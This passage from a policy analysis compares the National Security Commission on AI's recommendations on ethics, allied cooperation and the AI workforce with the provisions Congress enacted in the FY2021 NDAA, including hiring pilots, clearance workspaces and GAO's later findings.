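- **Models:** how developers trained and tested them, their limits, and any measures of fairness
- **Systems:** how data sets and models connect, and what problems those connections may cause

The agencies would then have to follow the strategy in future purchases and assess whether they had the resources to do so.

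The Act enacted neither the common strategy nor the assessment of resources. The nearest provision is section 5301, which requires NIST to develop a framework for managing the risks of AI. Like the Commission's strategy, the framework has NIST help people judge whether an AI system deserves trust. But it is for companies and other organizations in general, and it is voluntary, as *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA* notes, while the strategy would have been compulsory for a few agencies. The closest overlap is in a smaller part of section 5301, on best practices for describing the origins, purpose and authorized uses of training data. NIST published the risk framework in January 2023.

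The proposed expert board is also easily confused with a provision of the Act. The Commission wanted NIST and the NSF to assemble ethicists, social scientists and technical experts for one-year terms. These experts would hold a yearly briefing for purchasing officers, lawyers, engineers and inspectors general, who would take the lessons back to their agencies.

Congress did not enact the Commission's proposed board, which would have taught the people who buy and check AI systems. It instead created two bodies that advise leaders. Section 5104 creates a National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President and a new White House office on subjects ranging from competitiveness to the workforce. Section 233 creates a board of advisors for the JAIC, with ethics among its five duties.

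The last ethics proposal would have had the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI share their AI ethics courses with state, local and tribal police. Congress did not enact this either, but it did require the advisory committee to form a subcommittee on law enforcement to advise the President on bias, facial recognition and civil rights.

### Cooperation with allies

The six proposals on allies were all for the executive branch and came with no bill text. They are labeled "not enacted" here, but that label does not indicate whether Congress supported them.

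The commissioners began with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The partnership already had about 200 committees and working groups, but the United States had no overall policy for working with its partners on AI. The Commission proposed that a senior official lead this work across the government, compare the allies' strengths, and convene a group to plan joint research, data sharing and common testing standards. NATO and Asian allies could join later. A second official, in the Defense Department, would oversee joint military planning, and the department would host a series of AI wargames. The allies would also run pilot projects over three years, some on shared cloud computers.

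The commissioners argued that military advantage would depend on battle networks, their term for the systems that link sensors, commanders and weapons. Rivals could buy the same commercial technology as the United States, so the advantage would go to whoever connected it best. Allies whose systems could not exchange data would lose much of the benefit of fighting together.

Funding was the weak point in the memo's approach to allied cooperation. The commissioners complained that an existing Five Eyes program on military AI was unfunded and relied on volunteers, yet their public funding table has no entry for allied cooperation. Some cooperation went ahead anyway in September 2020, when the JAIC brought together defense officials from 13 countries, including the United States, in a new group called the AI Partnership for Defense.

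## Which hiring, training and talent proposals became law?

The Act includes nine of the memo's fifteen workforce recommendations, all with changes. Congress adopted proposals for the Defense Department to train its hiring staff, test new hiring methods and find out which employees could code. It did not adopt the proposals for mandatory AI training, faster security clearances or exemptions from federal qualification standards.

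### What the commissioners thought was wrong

Technologists who applied for government jobs often waited six months or longer, and many received better-paid offers in the meantime. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence put much of the blame on personnel offices, which had more say over hiring than the technical teams that needed the staff. Some had told world-class programmers and AI specialists that they were underqualified, usually because they lacked a recognizable degree.

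Successful applicants then waited for a security clearance. The Defense Department planned to cut investigations to 80 days for top secret clearances and 40 days for secret ones, but the decision after an investigation had become the longer delay. The government also kept poor track of its employees' skills, and managers relied mainly on word of mouth to learn which of them could code.

The evidence for these complaints comes mostly from interviews with unnamed officials. The commissioners' main published source on rejected experts was a 2019 study by a Pentagon advisory board, co-written by Gilman Louie, who was also a commissioner. The complaints are believable, but the commissioners did not estimate how many good candidates the government had lost, and the memo gives little idea of how common the problems were.

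The commissioners also conceded that the government already had "the vast majority of the authorities it needs" to hire AI specialists. They therefore made many proposals for agencies to use the powers they already had. In October 2020, NSCAI said it had tried to work within the existing system in most of its personnel proposals.

### The fifteen recommendations

The table gives the main requirement of each draft provision. Several provisions mention the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for most of the federal government.

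| | Draft provision | In the Act | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extend the Cyber Excepted Service, a faster hiring system, to AI jobs | None | Not enacted |
| 2 | Train and certify staff who hire technologists | Section 246: pilot training program | Enacted in changed form |
| 3 | Issue guidance that gives technical experts more say in hiring | Section 1751: review the guidance and revise it if needed | Enacted in changed form |
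| 4 | Let commands waive OPM qualification standards for AI jobs | None | Not enacted |
| 5 | Set targets of 20 and 30 days for interim clearances | None | Not enacted |
| 6 | Provide unclassified workspaces for staff awaiting clearances | Section 1101: Defense Department policy | Enacted in changed form |
| 7 | Test hiring based on portfolios of work | Section 247: pilot for certain applicants | Enacted in changed form |
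| 8 | Require yearly AI training for five years | None | Not enacted |
| 9 | Approve, record and reward voluntary online AI courses | Section 248: pilot on advanced technologies | Enacted in changed form |
| 10 | Test and reward coding and AI skills | Section 241: tests, records and rewards | Enacted in changed form |
| 11 | Add computational thinking to the military aptitude test | A separate add-on test | Enacted in changed form |
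| 12 | Employ professors part-time in government laboratories | Section 249: defense laboratories only | Enacted in changed form |
| 13 | Double Pathways internships and ease the move to permanent jobs | None | Not enacted |
| 14 | Open CyberCorps scholarships to AI students | None | Not enacted |
| 15 | Expand staff exchanges with AI companies | Section 1102: Defense Department exchanges | Enacted in changed form |

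Several of these provisions entered the House bill together. The amendment log of the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) for the committee's 1 July session lists a "package of recommendations" from the Commission that Stefanik offered. The House bill's table of contents, printed in the Congressional Record (2020), lists five workforce proposals as sections 242 to 246.

The section numbers changed in the final Act, so the September 2020 testimony is easy to misread. For example, section 246 was about professors in the House bill but is about training for personnel staff in the Act.

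### The course for personnel staff

The commissioners wanted everyone who hired software developers, data scientists or AI specialists for the Defense Department to understand the basics of those fields and know the faster ways to hire, which many personnel offices did not use. Their proposal would have given the department a year to develop a course on both subjects.

The draft set a target of certifying 20 percent of these staff in the first year and another 10 percent each year until the total reached 80 percent. That would have taken seven years:

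| Year of the course | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share certified | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

If the department had taken the full year to prepare, it would have reached the target in 2028. That is slow for a memo about urgent problems, and by then the training of staff certified in the first year would have been very old. The commissioners wanted agencies to update the course annually, but the draft did not require anyone to retake it. They defended the targets by pointing to similar practices at "some top-tier technology companies", citing an interview with one company.

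Section 246 made the course a pilot program on how to attract and keep technical staff. The House had called its version training "in artificial intelligence and related topics", so the emphasis moved from understanding AI to recruiting technical people in general. A pilot is also poorly suited to a target of training 80 percent of the people who do this work.

### Hiring by portfolio

A résumé is a weak guide to skill in AI, where some of the best people are self-taught. The commissioners noted that even formal education in AI could be hard to recognize, because Carnegie Mellon offered a degree in the subject but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose AI program was just as highly regarded, did not. They proposed that applicants who passed a first résumé screen submit three examples of their best work for technical experts to judge.

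The draft required a pilot within a year in at least one major command of each military department. Hiring managers there would use portfolios to assess all applicants for jobs in AI, data science and software development. Two years after the pilot began, the Secretary of Defense would report to Congress on how fast hiring was and whether managers and experts were satisfied with the people hired.

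The enacted pilot covers the same three fields but fewer applicants. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 247*, it applies only to "certain applicants" for jobs that the department can already fill by direct hire, without the usual competition. The portfolio counts for only part of the evaluation.

Limiting the pilot to direct-hire jobs makes it easier to run, because managers filling those jobs already have more freedom. But it also prevents the pilot from testing whether portfolios would work in ordinary competitive hiring, where personnel offices have the most control. The commissioners warned that portfolio reviews were "potentially harmful" if the reviewers lacked technical training.

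The Commission's draft of what became Section 1751 would have required the Secretary to issue guidance within 180 days favoring panels of experts over personnel officers in judging applicants. According to Stanford HAI, the Act keeps the deadline and the aim of making organizational leaders more responsible for hiring results. But it requires the Secretary to review existing guidance and issue new guidance only if needed.

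### Unclassified workspaces

New employees without a security clearance often cannot enter the buildings where their teams work. In the body of the memo, the commissioners asked Congress to require the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to give these employees somewhere to do unclassified work until they are cleared.

The staff's draft was narrower. It gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to issue guidance covering every defense facility where employees worked on AI, but the Secretary would only "work with" the other agencies on common standards. Interns and visiting experts could use the space if there was room. The draft did not require a report to Congress.

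Section 1101 also applies only to the Defense Department, but it covers personnel with pending clearances in general, not just those who work on AI. This improves on the draft, since engineers and analysts in other fields lose just as much time waiting for clearance.

### Professors in government laboratories

Technology companies often employ professors over the summer or during a sabbatical. The professors bring expertise, and they may send good students to the company when they return to teaching. The commissioners wanted government laboratories to hire professors in the same way. Some laboratories already did, but nobody had measured how often they did so or whether any students followed.

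The draft gave the Energy, Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies 180 days to set up programs. Each program would need at least ten positions in the first year, five of them for AI research, making at least 50 in all. The memo requested funding for many more, up to 330 professors, with 170 of them at Energy Department laboratories. Each program would also send Congress three yearly reports on the number of professors hired, the results of their research and the students recruited through them.

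Parts of the draft appear rushed. The section on intelligence laboratories has their directors judge research by its value to the Department of Homeland Security, apparently because the staff copied the wording from an earlier section.

Both chambers limited their versions to the Defense Department. In September 2020, Schmidt and colleagues asked Congress to add the other departments and the intelligence agencies, but section 249 covers only defense laboratories. The Energy Department was the largest omission, because more than half the professors in the funding request would have worked there.

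### Tests, courses and exchanges

Congress also addressed the complaint that the government did not know who could code. The commissioners had proposed a test modeled on the Defense Language Proficiency Test, which service members take to earn extra pay for useful foreign languages. Scores would go into personnel files and help decide assignments. The commissioners also proposed a second test for AI skills, since many AI specialists do little programming. Section 241 keeps this combination of tests, records and rewards.

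The aptitude test for recruits had not had a major revision since 2002. The commissioners wanted to add a section on computational thinking, which means breaking a problem into steps that a person or machine can carry out. Schmidt and colleagues described the Senate's version as "a variation" on their proposal. The Act provides for an add-on test instead of a new section in the main one. This avoids changing an exam that every enlisted recruit takes, but the services will find less hidden talent if they give the add-on only to people who already seem suited to technical work.

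The proposal for voluntary courses also became a pilot, under Section 248. The draft would have rewarded employees with time off for completing approved online courses in AI. The pilot covers "advanced technologies", a wider category.

The proposal on exchanges aimed to send more defense staff to AI companies and bring more of those companies' employees into government. One existing program exchanged only five people in each direction, and the draft would have added ten each way. Offices that lent out an employee often could not fill the gap, so a new central office would have held the absent employee's position, allowing the home office to hire a temporary replacement. Section 1102 covers these exchanges only for the Defense Department, although the commissioners had also wanted the intelligence agencies to take part.

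### What Congress left out

The broadest proposal would have required every service member and civilian employee of the Defense Department to take a yearly AI course for five years, at an initial cost of $20 million. The course would have explained what AI can and cannot do and how to collect and manage data. The commissioners argued that ordinary employees would maintain the data that military AI systems depended on.

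The commissioners knew that the idea would meet resistance. The Army had recently cut its mandatory training because it took time away from preparing for combat, and they called such resistance "well-justified". They answered that ignorance of AI did more harm to readiness than a yearly course would, but offered no evidence for that comparison. Even at one hour per person, a workforce of more than two million would spend over two million hours a year on the course.

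By October 2020 the Commission was also supporting training that the military services had designed. It asked for $10 million each for the Air Force's Digital University and programming initiative, and urged Congress to keep supporting a naval community college that would enroll 40,000 people. Congress returned to compulsory training in a small way in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which requires the department to cover the security risks of AI in its annual cybersecurity course.

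**Clearance targets** would have given people hired for AI, data science and software jobs priority over other applicants. The department would have aimed to grant interim secret clearances within 20 days and interim top secret clearances within 30, and briefed Congress every quarter on its progress. The commissioners expected resistance, because almost every organization thinks its own experts should come first. Their best argument was that AI specialists could easily find other work while they waited. They also pointed out that senior leaders had called AI their top technology priority, but this is less persuasive because leaders have many priorities and can't move all of them to the front of the queue. Congress did adopt unclassified workspaces, which let new hires do useful work while they wait but don't speed up their clearances.

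The draft would have let any command led by a two-star officer or civilian equivalent waive the Office of Personnel Management's qualification standards for the applicant whom a hiring manager judged best. The waivers would have helped people such as a gifted 19-year-old programmer without a degree, who could otherwise enter government only at grade 7 of the 15-grade federal pay scale. The commissioners acknowledged that the standards had made hiring fairer, but their draft required no report on how often commands used the waivers or whom they hired, so Congress would have had little way to spot favoritism.

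**The Cyber Excepted Service** lets the department hire outside the standard competitive process, but the law ties it to Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for operations in computer networks. AI jobs could qualify only as case-by-case exceptions. The draft would have opened the system to AI jobs throughout the department 30 days after the Secretary gave Congress a plan. The commissioners preferred this to a new hiring system because the number of existing systems already confused managers.

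**Pathways internships** are a route from university into permanent federal jobs. Interns had to work 640 hours before they could convert, which is 16 weeks of full-time work and longer than most summer breaks, and they had to convert within 120 days of finishing their program. The commissioners wanted to change these limits to 220 hours and 365 days. They also wanted the number of internships to grow by 20 percent a year until it doubled, which would take four years. In 2024, OPM used its own authority to cut the requirement to 480 hours and extend the conversion period to 180 days.

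CyberCorps pays for students' degrees in return for government service. It had supported 3,600 students since 2001, and 94 percent of them had gone to work in government. The Commission wanted to admit AI students, fund them for up to four years instead of three, and let them start the clearance process a year before graduation. The program's long record of success made this one of the Commission's better-supported proposals. The Senate's bill would have started a separate AI scholarship program, according to Schmidt and colleagues, but that did not reach the final Act either.

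### The intelligence agencies

The nine enacted provisions place their duties on the Defense Department, so they cover its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, but not those outside the department. Section 241 comes closest to covering the outside agencies, because it has the Secretary of Defense share information about the coding and AI tests with other national security agencies.

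Congress was only partly responsible for the intelligence agencies' small role in the law. The commissioners often addressed these agencies directly in the memo, but the staff's draft legislation mostly told the Secretary of Defense to encourage them or offer them a course. Only the sections on professors and Pathways internships would have required the Director of National Intelligence to run a program or meet a target. Congress limited the first to the Defense Department and left out the second.

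### Has the department counted its AI workforce?

The best public evidence on the results comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In December 2023, almost three years after the Act became law, GAO reported that the Defense Department had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce. The department had described some AI jobs and begun to label positions accordingly, but it had not made anyone responsible for finishing the work or set a deadline.

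Without a definition, the department could not say how many AI specialists it had, how many more it needed, or whether the pilots and new hiring guidance were helping. The commissioners had foreseen part of this problem and asked in their drafts for figures on hiring times, the use of direct hiring and the number of interns who stayed. But they did not ask for a count of the whole AI workforce, which the department would have needed to put those figures in context.
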